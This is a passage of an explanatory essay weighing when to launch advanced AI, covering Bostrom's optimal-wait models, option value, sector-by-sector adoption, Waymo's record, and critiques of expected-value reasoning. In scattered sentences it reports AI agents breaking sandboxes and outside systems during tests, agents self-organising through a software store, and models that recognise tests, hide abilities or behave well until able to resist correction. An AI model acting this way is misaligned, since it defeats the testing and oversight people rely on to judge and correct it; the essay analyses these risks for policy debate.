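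They reason that utilitarians care about well-being wherever it occurs, and have no basic reason to prefer a happy human to a happy machine. A utilitarian who wants to delay AI therefore needs a further premise, such as that AIs would have no experiences, would suffer, or would create less well-being than people would. Otherwise, the wish to delay comes from an attachment to the human species. The forum post *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* distinguishes three moral perspectives and concludes that a significant delay is clearly beneficial under only one of them.

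A common reply is that humans certainly have experiences that matter, while nobody knows whether AIs will. Defenders of the argument answer that this uncertainty doesn't favor either side, since AIs might have much richer lives than people. Others object to counting only well-being. One response to *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* suggests that which kinds of beings come to exist may matter far more than how many, and that humans who reflect on their values may come to agree with one another. People can also favor delay simply because they want humanity to survive, but they then concede that their case isn't strictly utilitarian.

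The case for delay does need the further premise that an AI civilisation would, on average, be less valuable than a human one, but the difference can be small. Suppose the AI civilisation would have, on average, 90% of the value. Cutting the risk of a takeover by one percentage point would then save 0.1% of the future's value instead of 1%. Over a billion years, that would still justify a delay of a million years.

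A small chance of an extreme outcome could push the average that high. If there were a 1% chance that AIs would have 100 times as much well-being as people, and a 99% chance that they would have none, the average would be 100% of the human level. Nobody has evidence that could rule such numbers in or out, so a strict utilitarian can't get a firm answer from this calculation.

### One risk, opposite verdicts

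The table applies some of these assumptions to one case, in which launching AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone and the only alternative is never to launch it. The risk stays the same throughout, but whether launching comes out better than never launching depends on the assumptions about benefits.

| Whose lives count | What success brings, and how to value it | Highest acceptable risk | Launch at a 10% risk? |
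|---|---|---|---|
| People alive now | 1,400 years of life instead of 40, every year equal | 97% | Yes |
| People alive now | The same, with strong risk aversion (γ = 0.8) | 51% | Yes |
| People alive now | The same, with every year equal except for a 3% yearly discount | 44% | Yes |
| People alive now | 60 years of life instead of 40 | 33% | Yes |
| People alive now | 41 years of life instead of 40 | 2.4% | No |
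| Present and future people, discounted | 10% growth, γ close to 1 | 35% | Yes |
| Present and future people, discounted | 10% growth, γ = 2 | 4.9% | No |
| Present and future people, discounted | Infinite wealth, γ = 2 | 7.1% | No |
| Present and future people, discounted | 10% growth and half the mortality, γ = 2 | 29% | Yes |
| All possible future people | An equally good future, without a 5% risk from other causes | 5% | No |
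| All possible future people | A future twice as good, without the same 5% risk | 52.5% | Yes |

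## How long would it be worth waiting?

The verdicts in that table compare launching now with never launching. Developers and governments can also launch later, which is often better than either. Someone might accept a 10% risk of extinction if the alternative were never having advanced AI, yet still prefer to wait two years if safety research would cut the risk to 5%. Whether the wait is worthwhile depends on how much each year of waiting would reduce the risk and how much people would lose from the delay.

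### A rule for the launch date

Let P be the probability that a launch kills everyone, and suppose that safety research shrinks P at a rate of g a year. While people wait, they face a background hazard m, the yearly risk of death or catastrophe from everything else. To reach a good future they have to survive both the wait and the launch:

chance of a good outcome = chance of surviving the wait × (1 − P)

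Another year of waiting makes the launch safer by g × P. It also costs m × (1 − P), because some of those who would have come through the launch die before it happens. Waiting pays as long as the gain is larger than the cost, so the best moment to launch is when the two are equal, which happens at

P = m ÷ (m + g)

Binder proposed this minimal model in 2021, and Bostrom cites it as a forerunner of his own. The rule counts only whether people reach the good future and ignores the value of the years before launch. This simplification is fair if life after a successful launch would be far longer or better than life now.

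Suppose the risk, P, starts at 50%, g is 10% and m is 2.5%. In the first year, waiting gains about 5 percentage points of safety, against a loss of about 1.25 points. After about 9 years, P has fallen to 20% and the yearly gain and loss are both 2 points, so it is time to launch. Waiting until then raises the chance of a good outcome from 50% to about 64%.

If m is 0.1% and everything else stays the same, the risk has to fall to about 1% before launching is best. That takes about 39 years, and the chance of a good outcome rises to about 95%.

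### Whose risk counts

The two values of m represent different views about whose lives count. A 2.5% yearly risk of death gives a person 40 more years on average, so it suits the person-affecting view, on which everyone who dies during the wait misses the benefits for good. The 0.1% is an assumed yearly chance that something other than AI wipes out humanity, or almost 10% per century. It suits the impersonal view, on which only the end of humanity counts as a failure, because people who die during the wait have successors who can enjoy the same future.

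No launch date is best for both people alive today and humanity as a whole. A 39-year wait would leave people alive today with a 37% chance of a good outcome, because most of them would die first. They would do better with an immediate launch, even at a 50% risk. But launching after 9 years would give humanity only a 79% chance of a good future, when it could have had 95%.

The 2.5% figure probably overstates how many people alive now would die during a short wait. About 62 million people die each year, which is less than 0.8% of the world's population. A constant 2.5% gives the right average lifespan but puts too many of the deaths in the next few years. With m at 0.8%, the rule gives a wait of about 19 years instead of 9. The yearly risk rises as people age, so the best answer is in between, probably closer to 19. Bostrom's longer models also use the constant 2.5%, so their waits are probably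 too short even if one accepts the view behind them.

The best date also differs from person to person. For someone in their late eighties, whose yearly risk of death is about 10%, the best choice under the rule is to launch at once at a 50% risk. Bostrom concludes that old, sick and poor people generally have the most to gain from an early launch, and that giving priority to the worst off would therefore mean a shorter wait. He adds that an old person might still want a later date for the sake of a grandchild.

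Governments can also have their own value of m. One that put the yearly chance of its country being destroyed in a war at 1% would launch once the risk from AI fell to about 9%, roughly 22 years before the date that is best for humanity.

### Why very fast and very slow progress both favor an early launch

Bostrom's fuller model also counts the years of life before launch. With a starting risk of 50% and safety improving by 10% a year, it gives a wait of 9.4 years, close to the simple rule's result. The table shows his results for other cases, with every year of life counted equally.

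| Yearly fall in the risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

When safety improves slowly, waiting reduces the risk too little to justify the delay. At a 50% risk that falls by 1% a year, another year makes the launch only half a percentage point safer, while the delay loses 1.25 points. When safety improves very quickly, a short wait is enough. If the risk falls by 90% a year, it goes from 50% to 5% in one year and to 0.5% in two, after which little risk remains. The longest waits come when safety improves at a rate between these extremes, or when the starting risk is extreme. At a 99% risk that falls by only 0.1% a year, the best wait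 in the model is 58 years, and with no progress at all, the best choice is never to launch.

The option to wait greatly lowers the 97% threshold from Bostrom's now-or-never model. If safety improves by 10% a year, launching immediately is best only when the risk is already below about one in five. Making the future after launch infinitely good would barely raise that figure, because a better future also gives more reason to protect the chance of reaching it.

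Discounting future years lengthens the wait much more when progress is slow. With a 50% risk and a 3% discount rate, the wait rises from 9.4 to 11.3 years at 10% progress, but from nothing to 29 years at 1% progress. If life after launch is also twice as good, the wait at 10% progress falls to 6.7 years, and adding moderate risk aversion raises it to 8.4. Launching after 8.4 years would still carry a 20.6% risk, or about one chance in five, of killing everyone.

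Nobody has measured g. Sandbox violations fell sharply between Mythos 5 and its successor. That would be very fast progress if the risk of catastrophe fell at the same rate, but the violations are only one kind of bad behavior in one set of tests. The model also depends on P falling while people wait. It may not fall if developers spend the time making the system more capable, because the added danger could outweigh any improvement in control.

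### Before and after the system exists

So far safety has improved at a constant rate, but Bostrom expects that to change once a system capable enough to launch exists. Until then, researchers have to study weaker systems and guess which findings will carry over. Afterwards they can examine the real system, test it under controlled conditions and use its abilities to speed up their work. He expects rapid progress at first, then diminishing returns once researchers have solved the easier problems.

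In one of his scenarios, the system already exists. The risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 3.6 months, 25% over the next year, 5% a year for the following five years, and 2% a year after that. A starting risk of 20% drops to about 14% after the first few months and 10.5% after 1.3 years. Five more years would only bring it down to about 8%, so the best time to launch in the model is after 1.3 years. The best wait is the same if the starting risk is 50%, although the risk at launch would then be about 26%.

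If safety research is much more productive once the system exists, it can make sense to build the system sooner. Suppose the capability would normally arrive in five years, with a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year until then. A developer who can't change the arrival date should pause for 3.6 months once the system exists, and launch after 5.3 years at a risk of about 8.2%. A developer who could build it immediately should do so and then pause for 1.3 years. That brings the launch forward by four years but leaves the risk at 10.5%. In the model, the earlier launch is worth the two extra percentage points of risk because it avoids deaths and delayed benefits.

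Bostrom sums up this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly until they have the capability, then be ready to slow down before they deploy it widely. He also thinks the pause will be easier to control than the arrival date, which depends on technical difficulty and competition.

Bostrom assumes the burst of progress, but there is some evidence for it. Anthropic's researchers learned how reckless Mythos 5 could be by rerunning the episode with the model, which nobody could have done before it existed. The same incidents count against another of Bostrom's assumptions, that the danger begins at launch, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were in a test, as were the Claude models that broke into outside systems. If a system can do severe harm while its developer is still studying it, hurrying to build it brings forward part of the risk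 that the pause is meant to reduce.

Very capable systems could also change the background risk of death before anyone launches them at scale, for example by making biological weapons easier to produce. In the scenario where the system already exists, doubling the yearly risk of death cuts the best pause at a 20% starting risk from 1.3 years to 6.6 months. If better medicine instead reduced the yearly risk of death to the level Bostrom expects from superintelligence, the best pause at a 50% starting risk would grow from 1.3 to 6.3 years, or to almost 15 years for people who discount the future by 1.5% instead of 3%. He thinks a sudden rise in the risk of death is more likely than a sudden fall, since new treatments take time to reach most people. But people could start waiting longer as soon as they were confident that better treatments were coming.

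### Letting tests decide

A fixed launch date makes sense only if nothing the developer learns along the way could change it. In another version of Bostrom's model, the developer doesn't know how dangerous the system is. Its starting risk is equally likely to be any of seven values between 1% and 99%. Each time safety work cuts the risk by another fifth, the developer runs a test, which the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk.

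A simpler case shows how the tests help. Suppose a system is equally likely to carry a 10% or an 80% risk, for an average of 45%. The safer system would pass nine times in ten and the more dangerous one twice in ten. After a pass, the chance that the system is the dangerous one falls from 50% to 18%, and the average risk falls to about 23%. After a failure, the average risk rises to about 72%. One pass is far from proof of safety, and although tests like these are better at exposing clearly terrible systems, they are poor at telling a 10% risk from a 20% one.

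The best plan is then to launch soon if the system keeps passing tests and to keep working on it if it fails. In the scenario described above, the average wait is 1.4 years if the system's starting risk is 1% and 8.9 years if it is 99%. Overall, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 to about 5 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In a scenario with faster safety progress after the first 1.3 years, testing shortens the wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years and slightly raises the risk at launch. Testing improves the expected outcome by only 3% or 4% in both cases, partly because Bostrom assumes the tests are infrequent and rather insensitive.

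The model leaves out the possibility that the dangerous system could recognise tests and behave well in them. It might then pass nine times in ten, as often as a safe one, so a pass would reveal nothing and the average risk would stay at 45%. This is already a practical problem, because recent AI models often suspect that they are being tested. Bostrom also argues that testing has little value unless the people in charge are willing to delay a launch when the results are bad.

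### The value of keeping a choice open

Economists had a general theory of such decisions long before anyone applied it to AI. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered whether to develop wilderness when nobody knows how much people will later value it. Henry made a similar argument about irreversible decisions the same year. They found that a project can be worth postponing even if its expected benefits exceed its costs.

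Suppose developing a valley is worth 100, and the untouched valley will turn out to be worth either 40 or 140, with equal probability. The average is 90, so developing it now has an expected gain of 10. If the developer waits a year to learn the true value, it can build only if the untouched valley is worth 40. That gives a gain of 60 half the time and nothing otherwise, or 30 on average. Waiting is better as long as the delay costs less than 20.

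That 20 is the option value, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. Environmental economists usually call it "quasi-option value", which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It depends on uncertainty, irreversibility and the chance to learn. If the developer could restore the valley cheaply, it could build now and change its mind later. It would face the same gamble a year later if it learned nothing by waiting. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, relates the idea to a similar theory of business investment, in which a company may gain by delaying a factory it couldn't resell.

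Option value, the benefit of keeping a choice open, is a reason to wait before launching a system that nobody could switch off. It is a much weaker reason to delay an agent that sends invoices, because the firm can stop using it tomorrow. It can also count against waiting, because a patient with a year to live may die during a delay that keeps the choice open for humanity as a whole.

### Adopting a technology one sector at a time

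Society doesn't have to launch a technology everywhere at once. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a faster-growing new one, such as generative AI. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses. If it does, some of the sectors that have adopted it will be unable to switch back. A sector should adopt it when

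extra output this year > chance of disaster this year × chance of getting stuck × loss if stuck

In their numerical example, there is a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, and if so it takes 20 years to arrive on average. The chance of disaster in the first year is therefore 1%. If it struck, half of the sectors using the technology would be unable to stop using it, and the yearly damage would be one to five times their output.

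Every year without a disaster is evidence that there won't be one. After 20 quiet years the probability that one is coming has fallen from 20% to

(0.2 × 0.37) ÷ (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.37) ≈ 8.4%

where 0.37 is the chance that a disaster on its way would have taken longer than 20 years to arrive. After 40 quiet years the probability is about 3%. The best path is therefore to begin with the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage, and to speed up as confidence grows. Bookkeeping might adopt AI agents long before the electricity grid does.

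In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology raises annual output growth from 2% to 2.6%, and almost 60 years if it raises growth to 3.8%. Faster growth lengthens the wait partly because they assume that a more capable technology does more damage in a disaster, so the potential loss grows with the benefits. A short delay also matters less when most of the benefits lie far in the future. Their formula implies that the faster technology should enter the safest sector sooner, after about 9 years instead of 18, but the most dangerous sector later. If the possible damage is small compared with the technology's output, faster growth favors faster adoption.

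These waits shouldn't be taken as forecasts for AI. The example assumes the new technology starts out no better than the old one, so adopting it early brings little gain. Agents can already do 41% of freelance projects, so they are further along than the example assumes. Acemoglu and Lensman themselves urge caution in interpreting their results and say the values of the main parameters are hugely uncertain.

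Their argument about companies depends less on the numbers. A firm that bears only part of the damage from a disaster will adopt the technology too early, and may also adopt it in the wrong places. For example, disinformation could be disastrous for democracy and still be profitable for a social media platform. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing use of the technology at different rates in different sectors. If that is too difficult, a government could ban the technology in the most dangerous sectors until the probability of disaster has fallen far enough.

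The main objection is to the model's assumption that society learns about the danger at the same speed whether one sector uses the technology or all of them do. Gans (2024) argues that if regulators learn about harms mainly by seeing AI in use, they should often want faster adoption, especially if they can reverse it. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's summary of his paper, explains that the case for a pause depends on learning about the harms during it.

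The record of AI agents partly supports Gans. Nobody had predicted in detail that hundreds of agents would organize themselves through a software store, and OpenAI learned about it by running them. But OpenAI ran them in a test, and a much smaller test might have revealed the same behavior. Some use is necessary for learning, but use everywhere wouldn't necessarily teach people proportionately more. Acemoglu and Lensman accept that learning from use could justify experiments in a few sectors.

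### What driverless cars show

Driverless cars are the best-measured example of this choice. They are AI agents that act in the physical world, and people have argued for years about how safe they should be before companies may put them on the road. *The Enemy of Good* (Kalra and Groves, 2017), a report from the research organisation RAND, compares two policies. One allows the cars as soon as they are 10% safer than the average human driver, and the other allows them only once they are nearly perfect.

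RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) compares an early release of self-driving cars with a late one. In the first scenario, the cars go on sale in 2020, when they are 10% safer than human drivers, and improve with experience until they are about 90% safer by 2035. They save 1.1 million American lives by 2070. In the second, regulators hold the cars back until 2040, when they are almost perfect. Drivers then adopt them faster, but the cars save only 580,000 lives by 2070. Kalra and Groves ran 500 scenarios, and early introduction saved more lives over the long term in all of them.

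The result depends on assuming that the cars are already safer than human drivers when they go on sale and that they improve with driving. Kalra warned that a public backlash after a crash could halt the industry, and thought the right policy was probably somewhere between the two. RAND disclosed that her husband was president of a company developing autonomous vehicles, and said that this did not influence the report.

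Waymo's self-driving cars have since driven about 271 million miles, enough to provide real data. Waymo calculates that they were involved in 841 fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have been over that distance, which implies about 185 crashes instead of 1,026 (Slashdot, *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%*, 2026). Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, calls the results promising but urges caution about the method.

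Outside researchers have found a smaller but still large advantage. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group, counted 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers over roughly 50 million miles. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports that Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. A good safety record in one place is therefore an unreliable guide to how the cars will perform in another.

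Waymo has expanded in stages. By November 2026 it ran driverless rides in 13 or 15 metropolitan areas, depending on the count, but took passengers on freeways in only five, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways after three drove into an active construction closure near Burlingame and a separate incident involved highway patrol vehicles. The department had already restricted Waymo after similar incidents in May, but the problem came back despite the company's corrections, according to *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (Technopolis News, 2026).

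Waymo then paused freeway rides in its other markets as well, but its cars kept running on city streets. It also continued testing on freeways with trained specialists, as EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026) reports. This is close to what Acemoglu and Lensman recommend, because a regulator withdrew the technology from the setting where it had proved dangerous, left it in use where it was working, and allowed the company to keep learning.

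The case supports gradual deployment more than it supports RAND's advice to deploy early. Waymo's cars are far more than 10% safer than human drivers, so we can't tell from their record what would have happened if companies had sold barely safer cars to the public in 2020. But if Waymo had kept its cars off the road until they could handle every construction zone, hundreds more people would probably have been hurt.

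### When one failure can't be undone

Driverless cars can be deployed before they are perfect because each failure is limited. A crash may kill several people, but everyone else can still investigate it, change the software and take the cars off the road. When Waymo's correction in May didn't work, the company got another chance. If an AI system's first serious failure were an existential catastrophe, nobody would be able to try again.

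In RAND's two examples, early introduction saves 520,000 more lives. The world has about 8 billion people, so an extra chance of extinction of roughly one in 15,000 would cause about as many deaths on average, not counting future generations. Nobody can measure a risk that small. Hundreds of millions of safe miles can show that a car rarely crashes, but years of safe use wouldn't rule out a one-in-15,000 chance that a powerful agent will one day escape control.

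Learning from use also becomes unreliable. It works for cars because crashes are frequent enough to study and mild enough to survive. Minor failures by AI agents can teach people something about major ones, as the break-ins of 2026 did, but only if the major ones have similar causes and give some warning. A misaligned system that behaved well until it was powerful enough to resist correction would produce a reassuring record until the disaster. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, each year without a disaster would then make people more confident than they should be.

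Most agents on sale today are much more like cars than like this. The wholesaler can switch off its invoice agent, apologise to forty customers and repair the mistake, so it has little reason to wait for perfection. Other decisions are harder to reverse. A company that offers a powerful model through its own servers can withdraw it, as Waymo withdrew its cars from the freeways. But once the company lets people download the model, it can't recall the copies, even if the first month of use shows the release was a mistake.

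## Is expected value the right way to decide?

A company has to rely on an estimate before it takes a step it can't reverse, and Bostrom, Jones and others base theirs on expected value. Some critics think nobody knows the probabilities well enough to calculate it. Others object that expected value leaves out things that matter, such as whether anyone asked the people at risk.

### Can anyone know the probability?

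In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that governments shouldn't base decisions on estimates of extinction from AI, because neither past data nor theory supports them. An insurer can count past accidents among similar drivers, but no past events are similar enough to extinction by AI to be used this way. Astronomers have seen thousands of small asteroid impacts and understand the physics, so they can work out how often to expect a large one. Nobody has a comparable theory of how AI and its governance will develop, so the estimates rest on personal judgement. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, estimates at the high end of the AI specialists' range were at least 100 times those at the low end of the superforecasters' range.

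A forecaster's good record doesn't show that her estimates of very small risks are accurate. Suppose two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%, even for one-in-a-million events. Her record will look almost perfect, because her only errors are small overestimates of things that hardly ever happen. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take about 100 million forecasts to show that the other forecaster was better under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another. So someone with an excellent record could be overstating the risk of extinction 10,000-fold without anyone being able to tell.

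The usual reply is that every policy implies some estimate, even if no one writes it down. Suppose that outside testing of frontier models would cost $8 billion a year, and that each of the world's 8 billion lives is worth $1 million. Extinction would cost $8,000 trillion, so the tests would be worth paying for if they cut the yearly chance of extinction by at least one in a million. A government that rejects them as too expensive is acting as if they would cut that chance by less.

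The example also helps show when unreliable numbers matter. Spread evenly over the years to 2100, the superforecasters' median comes to about one in 20,000 a year, so the tests would be worth doing even if they removed only 2% of the danger. The specialists' higher median leads to the same decision. But if AI would add just one year to the average person's remaining life, the highest acceptable risk is 2.4%, which is above the superforecasters' median and below the specialists'.

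Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, which might include cheap testing. But they reject restrictions on AI development, which they say would probably increase the risk of extinction. A reader commenting on their essay points out that if forecasts of extinction risk are unreliable, this one is too, and asks why policies shouldn't also have to work well if the risk is high. Both points are hard to answer without the kind of estimate Narayanan and Kapoor reject.

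### When the worst case dominates the sum

The economist Martin Weitzman raised a different problem in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). He showed that a very unlikely disaster can determine the whole result of an expected-value calculation, even though the disaster is the part people know least about.

His argument starts with what people can learn from experience. Suppose the damage from a technology follows a bell curve with a standard deviation, or spread, of 1. The chance of damage more than 5 above the average is then about one in 3.5 million. But researchers have to estimate the spread from limited data. If there is a 1% chance that it is really 3, and a spread of 3 gives such damage a chance of about 4.8%, the overall chance is

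0.01 × 0.048 ≈ 0.0005

or about one in 2,100. A small doubt about the spread has made the disaster more than 1,600 times as likely.

Weitzman allowed for every possible spread, which produces a "fat tail", where the chance of a disaster falls with its size much more slowly than on a bell curve. More data thins the tail, but no finite amount removes it, because extreme events hardly ever appear in the data.

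The next step is to multiply these chances by the losses. If each disaster in a series is ten times as bad as the one before but 100 times less likely, their expected losses might be 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on, which add up to about 0.11. If each is only ten times less likely, every one adds 0.1, and the total grows without limit. In Weitzman's model the harm grows even faster, because people who have already lost nearly everything suffer more from each further loss. He called the result the "dismal theorem". The sum is finite only if someone sets a limit on how bad things can get, and the answer then depends on that limit. Weitzman based his limit on the value of civilisation, which he hoped at best to know to within a factor of ten.

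For AI, the limit could be the number of lives at stake. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, calculates that a one-in-a-million chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 8,000 deaths on average. If the 10 million billion people who might one day live on Earth also count, the same chance amounts to 10 billion deaths, over a million times as many. Häggström takes the 8,000 figure very seriously but won't rest his case on it alone, because multiplying tiny probabilities by huge losses comes close to Pascal's wager. This is the argument that even a tiny chance that God exists makes it rational to believe, since the reward would be infinite.

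Other economists doubt how often the theorem applies. Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, agrees that the choice of probability distribution is important but finds that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, which many uncertain situations don't meet. *Testing the dismal theorem* checked three widely used climate-economy models. Two didn't support the theorem, and the third did so mainly when the future counted nearly as much as the present. There are no equally well-developed models of damage from AI to check.

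The good outcomes also have a fat tail. Bostrom calls his 1,400-year lifespan conservative, partly because it ignores more radical possibilities such as keeping backup copies of people's minds. In an expected-value calculation, a one-in-a-million chance that AI makes room for 10 million billion extra lives cancels out an equal chance of losing that many. Fat tails are a clearer reason for caution when the benefit is money, because extra money matters less to people the richer they are. For someone who counts lives and sets no limit on how much gains or losses can matter, the expected value depends on a guess about which extreme is more likely.

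Weitzman didn't want economists to abandon such calculations, or to treat small, uncertain probabilities as zero. One sensible check is to repeat the calculation with several different limits and see whether the conclusion depends on which one is used.

### Who has to prove what?

The precautionary principle is a way to decide without a reliable probability. In its stricter form, anyone who wants to do something that might cause severe and irreversible harm must first show that it is safe. Häggström applies this to AI developers, who he thinks should show before deployment that the risk is small. He doesn't ask for zero risk, because nobody could achieve it. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has proposed the name "Faust parameter" for the highest chance of extinction from AI that a person would accept, and put his own at 2%. Häggström doesn't give his, but says it is far below the current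 risk, which he puts in double digits. He also warns against applying such a figure to each new model separately, because the risks add up.

Häggström's precedent is the first nuclear test, in July 1945. Physicists had considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. In a report dated 1946, they concluded that this was very unlikely but still called further work "highly desirable". The atmosphere could not have caught fire, but the people who went ahead with the test didn't know that for certain. Häggström sees the same pattern with GPT-4. In its 2023 report on the model, OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 probably couldn't yet copy itself and gather resources on its own, and said that more research was needed, but released it anyway.

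In *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, Klotz (2026) extends the principle to AI that does exactly what people want. Horseshoe crabs have survived for more than 450 million years without general intelligence, while humans have existed for about 300,000 years and already threaten their own survival. Klotz concludes that intelligence itself may endanger the species that has it, and that people therefore have a duty to be cautious when building more of it. The evidence is weak because it relies on a single intelligent species, and most people care about more than how long a species lasts.

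The main objection to precaution is Bostrom's point that people AI could have saved would die during a delay. A strict rule against risking irreversible harm could therefore forbid delaying AI as well as launching it. If AI would prevent nearly all of the world's 62 million deaths a year, a one-year delay would have to cut the risk of extinction by about 0.8 percentage points to save as many lives as would be lost by waiting.

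But that figure holds only if AI would end nearly all deaths as soon as it arrived, and nobody has shown that either. If AI would prevent only a tenth of them, the delay would need to cut the risk by just 0.08 points. A consistent rule would require proof of both the promised cures and safety.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the burden of proof is on those who want to restrict AI. They must justify their estimates, because a liberal state shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. But if neither side can prove its case, the side with the burden loses. Häggström thinks current tests can't show that a very capable model is safe, since they can't cover every situation and the model might hide its abilities. If so, placing the burden on developers amounts to banning the most capable models, while placing it on governments could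 mean no restrictions until after a disaster. A more workable rule would require stronger evidence for steps that are harder to reverse, such as letting people download a powerful model.

### Asking the people at risk

Häggström asks readers to imagine a taxi reaching a drawbridge as it starts to lift. The driver asks the family in the back whether to try to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. Any sensible passenger would say no. Häggström accepts that AI could do far more good than saving five minutes. But the driver asks the passengers first, while AI companies have asked almost none of the 8 billion people whose lives they may be risking.

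Consent is a separate question from expected value, as Bostrom's own comparison with heart surgery shows. A surgeon can recommend an operation because it would probably add years to the patient's life, but still needs the patient's permission to perform it.

It is much harder to say whose permission a launch would need. Häggström accepts that giving every person a veto would go too far, because nobody could then carry out any project that affects everyone. In 2025 he asked instead for democratic elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed about it. In his 2026 criticism of Bostrom, he suggested that a launch should have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. He also complained that Bostrom's model mostly measures how well people's lives would go and ignores much of what they want. Someone who doesn't want to gamble might refuse even if it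 would raise their life expectancy, and Häggström considers it paternalistic to overrule them on the grounds that they misunderstand their own interests.

A majority vote also has problems. Healthy voters could choose a delay that deprives a dying patient of their only chance of a cure, or they could approve a launch that kills people who voted against it. No world election exists, and a launch approved by voters in one country would put everyone else at risk. These are good reasons to doubt that any procedure could obtain full consent, but they don't show that a few companies should decide by themselves. Laws passed by elected governments are a weaker form of consent than a referendum, but they give the public some say.

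### Killing most people to help the rest

A more disturbing objection is that the simple model treats a risk of killing everyone like the certain death of the same share of people, as Bostrom notes in a footnote. Suppose that a launch would certainly kill 97.1% of people and let the other 2.9% live for 1,400 years. The average would be

0.029 × 1,400 = 40.6 years

which is slightly more than the 40 years people have now, so the launch passes his simple test. Hardly anyone would accept this. Yet a 97.1% chance of killing everyone also passes, and it is arguably worse, because the certain massacre would at least leave about 230 million survivors.

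He answers that the simple model shows only how high the risk can be before a launch stops raising life expectancy, not that such a risk is acceptable. He also suggests that killing people chosen by lottery may be morally different from letting a technology go ahead, even if the numbers match, and that the lottery would have very unequal results.

This is a fair defence of the simple model, but his later models involve the same kind of trade. Under one set of assumptions, the best plan is to launch at a 20.6% risk of killing everyone. In that model, this is no worse than killing about 1.6 billion people for certain so that the rest can live much longer. The distinction between killing people and letting a technology go ahead may help defend a government that fails to stop a launch, but it is a weaker defence for the company that launches the system.

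### Who gains and who loses

Expected value adds up gains and losses regardless of who gets them. Prioritarians think a benefit matters more if it goes to someone who is badly off. Suppose launching now instead of waiting would benefit the old by 10 and harm the young by 12. The plain sum is −2, so waiting is better. If the old are worse off and their gains count one and a half times as much, the sum becomes 15 − 12 = 3, and launching now is better.

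This is why Bostrom thinks priority for the old, sick and poor favors speed. He argues that people in poor countries have less time to wait, even though they are younger on average, because their lives are shorter. Life expectancy at birth can differ by more than 25 years between the richest and poorest countries. The gap in the years people have left is much smaller, but it still exists.

The result also depends on what makes someone badly off. Bostrom imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30 unless they get a treatment that would let them live to 50, but there is only one dose. If people are worse off the fewer years they have already lived, the child has the stronger claim, which Bostrom finds implausible. He thinks it makes more sense to compare their total lifespans, which are the same, or the years they have left, which would favor the 20-year-old. For AI, counting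 the years people have left gives more weight to the old, and so favors an earlier launch. Someone who thinks everyone should first have a chance to reach 70 would give more weight to the young, who could lose decades if a launch went wrong.

The fairness argument's weakest assumption is that the benefits would reach the people it is meant to help. Bostrom acknowledges that citizens of the leading country and people involved in the launch might gain more than others, but he leaves such questions outside the scope of his paper. Although extinction would kill rich and poor alike, new treatments might go first to people who could pay for them.

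Suppose a woman in a poor country has 30 years left, and AI could give her another 20. If she is sure to get the treatment, a launch raises her life expectancy as long as the risk of extinction is below 1 − 30 ÷ 50, or 40%. If she has only a one-in-ten chance of getting it, she can expect two extra years, and the limit falls to 1 − 30 ÷ 32, or about 6%. At a 10% risk, whether she should want the launch depends on how likely she is to get the treatment. Many poor people also die of diseases that doctors can already prevent or cure, so there are ways to help them that carry no risk of extinction. But for someone with an incurable disease, developing AI quickly may still be the only hope.

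### Is the risk a roll of the dice?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the risk of disaster from AI depends on how carefully developers train and test their models, whether they hold back a model when something looks wrong, and how governments oversee them. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice". In his view, the right choices can make the risk very small, but never zero. Much of this debate instead treats the chance of disaster as a fixed number that people have to estimate.

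If he is right, the calculation should compare ways of building AI as well as the options of building it or not. Each way has its own probability of disaster, p, and its own cost of precautions, C:

EV = (1 − p) × G − p × L − C

Suppose the gain, G, is 100 and the loss, L, is 1,000. A careless project with a 10% risk of the loss and no precautions has an expected value of 90 − 100 = −10. A careful project with a 2% risk and precautions that reduce the value by 5 has an expected value of 98 − 20 − 5 = 73. In this example, whether the technology is worth developing depends on how carefully it is developed.

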